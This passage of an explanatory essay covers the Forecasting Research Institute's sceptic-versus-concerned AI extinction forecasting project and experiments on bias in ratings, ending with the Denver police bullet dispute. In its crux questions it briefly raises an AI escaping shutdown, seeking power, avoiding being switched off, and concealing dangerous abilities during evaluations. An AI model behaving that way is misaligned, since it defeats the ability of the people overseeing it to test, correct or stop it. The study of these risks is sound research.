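FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested some of this group. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

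The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk. Participants then argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with one member of the other group. On the call, each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when the discussion turned combative. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

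The forecasts barely converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Most participants changed their forecasts, whereas about a third of the adversaries in the study by Isch and colleagues reported a shift. But the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics stayed at about 20 points.

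Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or reasoned differently about the world in general.

### Stating the other side's case

In a survey after the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, concerned participants wrote that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that humans could probably stop a dangerous system in time. The sceptics gave much the same reasons. They could also explain why controlling AI is a hard technical problem, why competition might make developers careless, and why an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, an idea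 called instrumental convergence.

This is fairly good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but the sceptics made one telling omission. They left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project.

That argument has the same structure as the sceptics' main one, but applies it to survival instead of disaster. If a disaster requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 3%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance, all five hold only 33% of the time, so the risk is 67%. Both calculations are correct, and the groups disagree about which case is more like AI.

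The check was also informal. FRI's researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and they didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants complained, unprompted, that the other group had misunderstood their arguments. A stricter test would ask people who hold a view to tell genuine statements of it from opponents' imitations.

The same exercise would be easy to try on the rent memo. An economist who can't state the case for the memo's recommendation in terms its supporters accept may have marked the memo down for an argument it doesn't contain. Judging by FRI's experience, though, two economists who both pass could easily still give ratings four points apart.

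### How FRI scored a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for a quick forecast of about ten minutes and four for a forecast of about an hour. Nearly all concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

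Call the catastrophe U and the crux event C. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happened. It depends on how far the person's forecast would move and how likely each move is, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen has little value. FRI measured each move with this formula, in which q is the old forecast, p is the new one and the logarithms are to base 10:

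D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the improvement in accuracy that a person would expect from replacing q with p, if p is right. Averaging over the two possible outcomes gives the value of information:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

The logarithms give a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than a linear scale would, which matters when half the participants' estimates are close to zero. FRI also expressed each value as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

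The value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know whether C happened. If their forecasts are a and b, the gap between them is

G = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is today's gap minus the expected later one:

VOD = G now − [w × G if C happens + (1 − w) × G if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, which FRI got by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the question should bring the two people closer together (a convergent crux), and a negative one means it should drive them further apart (a divergent crux).

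### An invented pair

Suppose Anna puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI will copy itself to other computers and evade its owners by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 30% if that happened. Ben puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of such an escape at 10%, and would raise his forecast to 5% if it happened.

The remaining numbers follow because today's forecast must equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each. For Anna, 0.20 = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × x, so x is 15.7%. For Ben, 0.01 = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × y, so y is 0.56%.

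| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of the event | 30% | 10% | |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 15.7% | 0.56% | 15.2 points |

Anna's odds on the event are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and Ben's are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.22, which is a probability of 17.9%. The expected gap is 0.179 × 25 + 0.821 × 15.2, or 16.9 points. They started 19 points apart, so the question should close about 11% of the gap, or 13% on FRI's logarithmic scale.

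This is a good crux by most standards, and Ben would multiply his forecast by five if the event happened. But the event probably won't happen, in which case Anna would lower her forecast a little, Ben would lower his very slightly, and they would still disagree.

The gap shrinks only because Anna and Ben disagree about how likely the event is. Neither can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, since any expected change should already be in it. If they gave the event the same chance, the expected gap would still be at least 19 points. A good crux is therefore an event that both sides think is important but only one side expects.

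### What the real cruxes could do

The best convergent crux was close to the invented one. The question was whether METR (a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question, in its quick or longer version, was the one most likely to bring them closer to agreement.

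For the pair in the middle of the ranking, the question was expected to close 5.35% of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. The sceptic, under the alias Blake, put the risk at 0.20%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake's estimate would hardly move with either answer, while Yael's would rise to 30.5% if the answer was yes and fall to 19.4% if it was no. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the result as a fall of 1.22 points in a gap of 22.7, but they apply the logarithmic percentage to the gap in percentage points. Weighting the two later gaps by their probabilities gives a fall of about 1 point.

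The figures below are group medians for some of the other questions. FRI calculated each median separately, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1% / 0.10% |
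| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.39% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.67% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.82% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

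The groups disagreed most about the chance of mandatory testing, but the outcome had little bearing on their main dispute. The median person on each side wouldn't have changed their forecast of catastrophe either way.

The two groups mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and war between major powers. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI being caught seeking power, for instance by swinging an election on its own initiative. For each group, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would completely ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, which made that question the strongest divergent crux. If the researchers stayed worried, as both groups expected,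 the concerned group would become more worried and the sceptics' views would not change.

Even people in the same group could interpret an event in opposite ways. Five concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 points if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but a sixth, Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI with those abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so a successful demonstration would probably mean that the AI was on our side. An adversary who asked only whether the finding would change their minds would have missed this disagreement, because all six would have said yes.

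This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that different expectations for 2030 explain most of the dispute. FRI never asked what people would believe if several of the events happened together, and three or four alarming ones in a row might change a sceptic's view considerably. Someone may also think of a question that explains more of the dispute. With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking below the top few questions was noise.

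The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect the answer to any question to change those forecasts. Someone at 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise them to 1%. On a call, one sceptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then decided that the forecast was probably too low already, and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001%.

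### Different expectations for the longer run

The groups agreed closely about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

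Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and delays while businesses adopted the technology. They also put the chance that society would develop such AI and then not use it widely at 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Many of them accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no reason to expect those goals rather than harmless ones.

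The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The main point of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within that time.

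It is a striking result, but some of the agreement comes from asking a broader question.

The median forecasts for the same set of outcomes before 2100, the period the two groups had been arguing about, were 35% for the concerned group and 7.6% for the sceptics. That gap is wider in percentage points than the one between 20% and 0.12%, although the concerned group's figure is about 5 times the sceptics' instead of about 170 times. The sceptics put most of their risk after 2100, so the groups partly disagree about when things will go wrong, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to do now.

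Participants disagreed about both the likelihood of very fast economic growth and its effect on the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that humans had kept powerful AI under control.

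### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups trust different kinds of argument. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans spread. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

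The evidence for this explanation is mostly quotations from the discussions. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary reasonably objected that if the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only about AI, that isn't a general worldview and could be special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since the historical record is evidence against the prediction. FRI asked only about AI, so its data can't distinguish between these possibilities. A reasonable test would be to give both groups an unrelated dispute with the same structure.

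Of the four explanations, misunderstanding looks the weakest, and different expectations about the period after 2030 look the strongest. Those expectations probably depend on how much people trust theory, so the last two explanations are hard to separate.

### What the answers in 2030 could show

Most of the questions run until 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answers to show which side made better short-term forecasts, but they leave open how much that should count when judging that side's forecast for 2100.

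The concerned group generally expected faster AI progress than the sceptics, though not on every question. The concerned group gave a 33% chance that an AI would be more accurate in 2030 than the median forecast of ten superforecasters, while the sceptics gave 19%. But the sceptics gave a 20% chance that an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open Hilbert problems or one of the open Millennium Prize problems, compared with 10% for the concerned group.

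Whichever group is right about these two questions, the answers should hardly affect the main dispute. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if an AI solved a famous mathematical problem and 23.75% if none did. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, so even a solution would leave the groups about 20 points apart. If an AI beat the superforecasters, the concerned group's median would be 26% and the sceptics' 0.20%.

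### When a stated crux is too weak

Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference, but several later lowered their forecasts because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Forecasts also varied with the time participants spent on a question. When asked about two escalating AI disasters, the concerned group gave a median forecast, if the disasters happened, of 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, which was below the group's initial median.

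A sincere and precise statement of what would change someone's mind can therefore still be unlikely to change it. Suppose the economist who favours rent control thinks there is a 20% chance that a cap would cut supply. She promises to raise that to 70% if building permits fall by a fifth in a nearby city that has just capped rents. That would be a large change, but if she gives such a fall only a 2% chance, she is 98% confident that she will end up at 19%.

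The council can find this out by asking for two numbers along with the promise: how likely she thinks the result is, and what she believes now. It should ask the other economist for the same numbers. If he thinks a fall in permits is 60% likely, the test is worth waiting for, because the result will surprise one of them. If he also says 2%, they should look for a different test.

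## Experiments on fixing criteria before seeing the case

The forecasters in the AI risk project tried to predict what would change their minds, and several were wrong. Agreeing on rating criteria is easier, because raters only have to say what good work looks like. It is also easier to study, because researchers can have some raters fix their criteria before seeing the case and others afterward, then compare the scores.

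### Choosing a police chief

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2005. Participants assessed applicants for police chief. Some applicants were "streetwise" and others "educated", and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each background.

Participants favoured men for the job, and they gave more importance to whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had. If they had simply valued street experience more than education, they would have favoured the streetwise applicant of either gender. The applicant's gender affected how much participants thought toughness and communication skills mattered in a police chief, but not how tough or how good at communicating they thought the applicant was.

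Here the prior view entered the rating through the weights given to the criteria, the second of the four ways it can do so. A form that recorded only the applicants' strengths and weaknesses would have looked fair.

In the third experiment, some participants committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and among them the discrimination disappeared. Someone who has just written that education matters most can't quietly give it less weight when the educated applicant turns out to be a woman. Committing early therefore kept participants from changing either the criteria or the weights to suit the applicant. It didn't constrain how they scored applicants on each criterion, but the bias in these experiments wasn't in those scores.

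Participants who shifted the criteria in favour of men also thought of themselves as more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen found that making people feel objective led them to rely more on sexist beliefs. If that is right, a council that only asked its two economists to be objective about the rent memo might make them more biased.

### The replication

The samples in those experiments were small, and the central finding did not replicate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the first of the 2005 experiments with a much larger sample, combined with material from the 2007 follow-up. Uhlmann was a co-author, so this wasn't a hostile replication. The team also preregistered what four competing explanations predicted about a stereotypically male job.

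| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People favour men and adjust the criteria to justify it (the 2005 view) | A preference for men and criteria that suit them, especially when people feel objective | Male evaluators preferred women, especially when made to feel objective; no overall shift in criteria |
| Stereotypes change how people see the applicants | A preference for men, who seem more capable than women with the same description | No overall difference in how people saw the applicants |
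| People who oppose sexism favour women | A preference for women, strongest among those who reject sexism | True of male evaluators but not female ones; people who rejected sexism did favour women |
| People guess the purpose of the study and try not to look sexist | A preference for women, strongest among people used to such studies | True of male evaluators but not female ones; people who had done a similar study did favour women |

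Male evaluators slightly preferred women, by 0.128 standard deviations. Female evaluators had almost no preference (0.018 in favour of men). One result did fit the 2005 view. Male evaluators who had just suffered a blow to their self-image became less favourable towards women, though they still didn't prefer men.

The original result may have been a fluke of small samples. Attitudes may also have changed, since more than a decade had passed and the #MeToo movement had taken place. Tierney and colleagues tentatively favor the fourth explanation, partly because men worry more than women about appearing sexist.

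The large replication did not include the third experiment, in which people committed to criteria first, so nobody has shown that result to be wrong. But the evidence for it is weak. It came from one small experiment, and the bias that commitment was supposed to remove did not appear in the large replication. An experiment can't show that commitment removes a bias if the participants don't have that bias.

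People may still bend criteria to suit their preferences, but those preferences may have changed since 2005. In the replication, participants who considered themselves highly objective adjusted the criteria in favour of women. However, this pattern appeared in one subgroup of a study that examined two dozen effects, so it could easily be chance.

Of the 194 other scientists who forecast the main result, 184 wrongly expected male evaluators to discriminate against women, and the average forecast was a preference for men of 0.357 standard deviations. It is therefore risky to correct ratings for a bias just because everybody assumes it is there. If the council added two points to the sceptical economist's score to offset a dislike of rent control, it might be correcting someone who had already overcorrected. An economist who knows that the council is looking for bias has the same reason to be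 generous to an unwelcome memo as the men in the study had to be generous to women.

### One piece of writing under two names

A school rubric differs from a personal commitment because somebody else supplies the criteria. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, education researcher David Quinn describes his experiment testing whether a rubric reduces racial bias. Each of the 1,549 teachers read a second-grade boy's short account of his weekend, in a child's handwriting. The two versions were identical except for his brother's name, which was either Dashawn, suggesting that the writer was Black, or Connor, suggesting that he was white.

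Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what counted. They then rated it on a four-point rubric about how well the writer recounted an event. They couldn't go back to change the first rating.

| Scale | "Connor" version | "Dashawn" version |
|---|---|---|
| At grade level or above | about 35% | about 30% |
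| Recounts an event with some detail, or better | about 37% | about 37% |

The gap on the first scale was 4.7 percentage points overall, about 8 points among white teachers and 7 points among female teachers. Teachers of colour and male teachers showed no clear bias. The gap disappeared on the rubric.

Quinn also measured teachers' racial attitudes, using a test of how quickly they associated Black and white faces with competence and a direct question about how warmly they felt toward each group. Neither measure predicted which teachers graded unequally. Quinn notes that the study may have been too small to detect a link and that researchers dispute whether the speed test is valid for individuals. Still, the result suggests that a council couldn't count on a questionnaire to find unbiased raters, and that it may be more practical to change the form than the raters.

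The rubric set the criterion for teachers, and because there was only one, there were no weights to argue about. Teachers could still have scored the two boys differently on that criterion, but on average they didn't.

The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. If about half the teachers read each version, the margin of error on each gap is nearly 5 points either way. The gap on the vague scale is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the study could easily have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points on the rubric. Every teacher also used the vague scale first, and giving that rating may have changed how some approached the second. Quinn concedes that the different lengths of the scales could also have affected the results.

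The two scales also measure different things. "Grade level" can include spelling, grammar and imagination, while the rubric covers only the recounting of an event. Perhaps teachers judged the boys' storytelling equally but were harsher about one boy's spelling. If so, the rubric removed the bias by leaving out spelling. A rubric for the rent memo that covered only side issues would remove bias in the same way.

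A rubric can also prevent one bias but not another. When teachers in a later experiment graded an essay with a standards-based rubric, the pupil's race did not affect the grade, but their expectations of the pupil still did. Some teachers also changed the standard for mastery. Here bias enters at the third point, the score on each criterion, which is the most relevant one for the economists. An economist who expects a memo against rent control to be careful may read an ambiguous paragraph as careful.

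Schools can also hide the pupil's name, as the Fordham Institute's *reducing grading bias against black students* recommends for older pupils' work. The equivalent for advice would be to hide its conclusion, and two sets of experiments have tried something close to that.

### Choosing a method before learning what it found

Charles Ebersole, then a doctoral student in psychology, asked parents and people who intended to have children to read about two studies comparing home care with day care. One study used random assignment, in which chance decides which kind of care each child gets. The other used statistical matching, which compares children whose parents chose different kinds of care but who are otherwise alike. Some participants said which method they thought was more valid before they learned the results, and others didn't.

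In Ebersole's *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), participants who hadn't committed in advance rejected the method and findings of whichever study contradicted their beliefs about child care, much as the students did in the 1979 death penalty experiment. Among participants who had committed, Ebersole found no link between their initial beliefs and their ratings of the evidence. These participants also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

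This experiment is much closer to the rent memo than the police chief experiments are, because the bias concerned a conclusion rather than a person. Committing in advance kept participants from choosing their standard for judging a method afterwards. It also seems to have kept their prior beliefs out of the scores, since a participant who has named random assignment as the better method cannot easily call a randomised study weak.

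The extra change in beliefs is consistent with the idea that commitment prevents double counting, since a reader who judges the method first can't mark a study down for its conclusion. But a bigger change isn't always an improvement, because a well-designed study can still be wrong.

In their reanalysis of Ebersole's data, Tierney and colleagues also found that actual parents, who had already made the choice, were just as likely as intending parents to favour studies that agreed with them. Higher stakes therefore neither reduced nor increased the bias, so reminding the economists that the council's vote is important probably won't help much.

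The other finding concerned people who believed that home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. They presumably hoped that day care was just as good. An earlier study, also co-authored by Uhlmann, had reported that such people favoured whichever method gave the result they hoped for. In Ebersole's much larger sample, they favoured the method that gave the result they believed, and their hopes apparently had no effect, at least on this subject.

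Ebersole also tested commitment to a prediction, which is relevant to the fourth point of entry, what people take a result to show. Participants did a difficult anagram task and reported how well they expected to do, either before or afterwards. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual scores and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Those who reported afterwards had, in effect, moved their prediction towards their actual score, so they had less to learn from the result.

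That supports registered predictions fairly directly, although an anagram score is harder to explain away than the results Kahneman and Treisman argued over.

### Rating a study before seeing its results

A cleaner version of Quinn's experiment would randomly assign raters to use either a rubric or an overall judgment on the same work, and compare how closely the scores follow the raters' existing opinions. The nearest recent work randomised the timing of the rating instead. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) describes four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people, later published in a journal as *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024). To make the comparison fair, Celniker compared people with similar political views who rated the quality of a study's methods either before or after they knew its results.

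In all four experiments, prior beliefs influenced ratings more among people who already knew the results than among like-minded people who didn't. The effect came mostly from marking down unwelcome studies rather than marking up welcome ones. Rating the methods before seeing the results also affected how credible people later found unwelcome evidence and how they revised their beliefs.

Blind rating acts most directly on the third point of entry, because raters can still be harsh or generous but can't yet know whom that helps. It also closes the first two while the result stays hidden, because people who choose or weigh criteria in their heads can't know which choice suits them.

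Celniker concludes that the experiments refute the strong claim that apparent political bias is just people trying to be accurate. The timing effect alone doesn't quite support that conclusion. On the Bayesian argument discussed earlier, a surprising result is a reason to suspect the methods, so a perfectly rational reader would also give different ratings before and after seeing it.

Such a reader would show the same lopsided pattern. In the earlier rent control example, a result that agreed with the reader raised the chance that the study was good by 12 points, while a result that disagreed lowered it by 24. Unexpected results are rarer, so each one should change the reader's opinion of the study more. So judging unwelcome studies more harshly doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

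Celniker's better argument is that people's political feelings affected their ratings separately from their expectations. Wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is, so Bayes' rule can't justify a rating based on that wish. But the feelings and expectations were "highly intertwined", and if a questionnaire measures expectations imperfectly, some of their influence will look like the influence of feelings. Ebersole's data on child care also point the other way. Hopes may well matter more in politics than in child care, but the question seems open.

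A blind score leaves out the economist's opinion of rent control, so the council doesn't need to settle whether that opinion would have affected the score through dislike or through reasonable suspicion.

A policy memo is harder to divide than a scientific study. A study's methods section usually makes sense without the results, but in the rent memo, a page on why landlords stop building reveals the recommendation well before the last paragraph. The council could first show the economists only the memo's list of sources, how they were chosen and the method behind its estimates, and ask for scores on those. But the memo's quality depends in large part on whether its conclusions are sensible given its sources, and nobody can rate that without seeing the conclusions.

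### What changes when an opponent is involved

None of these experiments had people negotiate their criteria with someone who disagreed with them. Quinn gave the teachers a rubric, and the other participants committed only to their own judgments. Such a commitment can make each rater more consistent without making two raters agree more. If one economist commits to giving housing supply 80% of the weight and the other commits to 20%, neither has adjusted the weights to suit the memo, but their totals will be as far apart as before.

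Early commitment also worked under a condition that rarely applies to policy disputes. Ebersole's participants could not know whether random assignment would favour home care or day care, so they could not choose a method to get the conclusion they wanted. The economists have argued about rent control for years, and both know that weighting supply heavily will usually hurt a memo in favour of a cap. They can therefore choose criteria that favour their side before reading the memo.

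An opponent might help here, since the economist who loses from an 80% weight on supply has good reason to object to it. An opponent's scrutiny is the main thing a negotiated rubric adds to a private commitment, and these experiments didn't test it. The opponent could also make matters worse by turning a sincere disagreement about what matters into a bargain over the total score.

One way to tell the two kinds of criteria apart is to ask both economists, before they see the memo, which recommendation each criterion is likely to favour. They might agree that "reports studies that contradict its conclusion" and "gives a range for each estimate" favour neither. Fixing the instructions early should work for those criteria roughly as it did in the child care experiment. But they will both name the same side for "effect on housing supply", so the weight on that criterion won't be a neutral choice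 even if they set it before seeing the memo.

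## The Denver police bullet dispute

The economists cannot agree on the weight for housing supply in their rubric, because both know which recommendation it favours. In the 1970s, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman faced the same difficulty in a real dispute over which handgun bullet the police in Denver, Colorado, should carry. They had some people score the bullets and others decide how much each criterion mattered. Hammond and Adelman described the work in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), and Dhami and Mumpower retell it in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018).

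### The argument over hollow points

In 1974, the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they thought had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to incapacitate a person so that they can't fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact, and claimed that this made it better at stopping people and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and minority groups replied that hollow points caused worse injuries and were really dum-dums, the expanding bullets that international agreements bar armies from using. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned hollow points.

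Other parts of the country were having the same argument. The New Jersey State Police set out their case against the older type of bullet in *State Police Ammunition* (1974). They cited a 73% rise in violent crime between 1960 and 1967, an increase in the number of officers killed from 55 in 1963 to 86 in 1969, and cases in which officers had shot gunmen who then killed them. Only the last point is about bullets. A newspaper report in *Correspondence and Media Clippings RE: Use of Dum Dum Bullets* quotes Stephen Nagler of the state's ACLU chapter, who said that hollow points put bystanders and suspects at greater risk of death. He and the police could both have been right, since the police were talking about the risk to officers.

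Denver held public hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts, which made the dispute worse. An expert who recommends a particular bullet has to weigh a bystander's safety against an officer's, and knowledge of ballistics doesn't help with that. Council members had to decide which expert was right about wounds. Hammond and Adelman concluded that the policymakers and the ballistics experts had taken on each other's roles and were poorly suited to them. When two experts recommended different bullets, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about what the bullets did or about what a police bullet should do.

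The science wasn't settled either. The federal government had commissioned tests in 1973 to compare cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people, but *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* (National Bureau of Standards, 1975) reported that even medical examiners disagreed about hollow points.

### How Hammond and Adelman split the question

Hammond and Adelman first found out what the policymakers wanted from a bullet, and arrived at three dimensions:

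1. stopping effectiveness
2. the probability of serious injury
3. the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. They didn't have to say which bullet Denver should buy. Officials and citizens dealt with the weights and didn't score any bullets. The total for each bullet was a weighted sum:

Total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + (w₃ × s₃)

Here s is the experts' score on a dimension and w is that dimension's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For the two kinds of harm, a safer bullet has to get a higher score, because otherwise greater harm would raise a bullet's overall score.

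Adelman later described the arrangement in terms of three kinds of judgement. Policymakers should make value judgements, which are about what ought to be, and experts should make factual judgements, which are about what is or will be. Evaluative judgements combine the two into a decision. In Denver, the formula did this, so nobody could adjust the final answer without openly changing a score or a weight.

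Hammond and Adelman gave the three dimensions equal weight. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet, was less likely to cause serious injury, and posed less of a threat to bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police started using it.

The experts' ratings showed that a bullet could be better for officers without being worse for everybody else, though the two camps had argued as if it couldn't. Stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated. A bullet that made a wide wound and then stopped could therefore do well on both. The chief had said something similar about hollow points, but opponents found it hard to take the point seriously when the bullet in question was one they wanted to ban.

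This is a single case, described by the researchers themselves and two later admirers of Hammond's work. The police and the council had the power to decide, so their acceptance settled the matter in practice, but the ACLU may not have been satisfied. No one can observe how the same shootings would have gone with the old bullet. Unlike participants in an adversarial collaboration, the opponents didn't design a test together or say what would change their minds; Hammond and Adelman designed the procedure for them.

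Denver was also lucky that the new bullet beat the old one on every criterion. This gave it the higher total under any set of weights, as long as none was negative. Both camps therefore had a reason to prefer it, however much they disagreed about what mattered. The weights only affected the choice among the possible replacements.

### Agreeing on every score and still disagreeing

Suppose the choice had been between two new bullets, and the experts had scored each one out of 10, with higher scores always better. The scores and weights here are invented.

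| Criterion | Bullet A | Bullet B | Police weight | Critics' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping effectiveness | 9 | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| Avoiding serious injury | 4 | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Avoiding harm to bystanders | 5 | 7 | 20% | 40% |
| **Total with police weights** | **7.2** | **6.0** | | |
| **Total with critics' weights** | **5.4** | **7.0** | | |

The police get 7.2 for Bullet A from (0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.2 × 5). They prefer A and the critics prefer B, although both sides agree on all six scores. More ballistics testing won't help settle this unless it changes a score. If the old bullet had scored 4, 3 and 4, both sides would want to replace it but would disagree about what to buy instead.

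Even if the two sides compromise on equal weights, the winner can depend on how the criteria are grouped. Weighting the three criteria equally gives A an overall score of 6.0 and B 6.7, so B wins. But two of the three criteria are about harm, so harm gets two thirds of the weight. Suppose the police object that these two are nearly the same and should count as one. Averaging them gives A 4.5 for avoiding harm and B 7.5. With the same scores but half the weight on avoiding harm and half on stopping effectiveness, A gets 6.75 and B gets 6.25, so A wins.

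This could have mattered in Denver because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were, according to Dhami and Mumpower, almost perfectly confounded, meaning that a bullet that did well on one did well on the other. Giving the three criteria equal weight was therefore much like giving a third of the weight to stopping effectiveness and two thirds to avoiding harm. That may have been a good policy, but it wasn't neutral, and a police negotiator who noticed might have asked for different weights.

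### Reporting a total for each side

If a rubric reports one set of scores and two totals, one using each side's weights, the police and the critics can see that they disagree about the weights. The rubric can't determine whose weights are right, so the council has to choose between two openly stated priorities, as elected officials should.

The usual alternative is to average everyone's weights. In *Field testing of a multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) framework*, a committee of nine in South Africa used a weighted sum to assess a screening test for cervical cancer. Each member's weights added up to 1, and the researchers multiplied the average weight for each of 14 criteria by its score. Averaging is reasonable when committee members want roughly the same thing. But the rent memo, strong on supply and weak on tenants, got 7.8 under one economist's weights and 4.2 under the other's.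 Averaging their weights puts half on each criterion and gives the memo 6.0. Neither economist agrees with that score, and a council that saw only the 6.0 would think the memo was mediocre at everything.

Separate reporting can also show that two groups disagree less than they expected. *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework* gives the weights that the general public and health professionals put on five broad considerations when deciding which health technologies deserve priority. Both groups ranked the same three highest. Their weights clearly differed only on economic impact, which mattered more to the professionals. If the Denver police and their critics had been that close, their dispute could have been much shorter.

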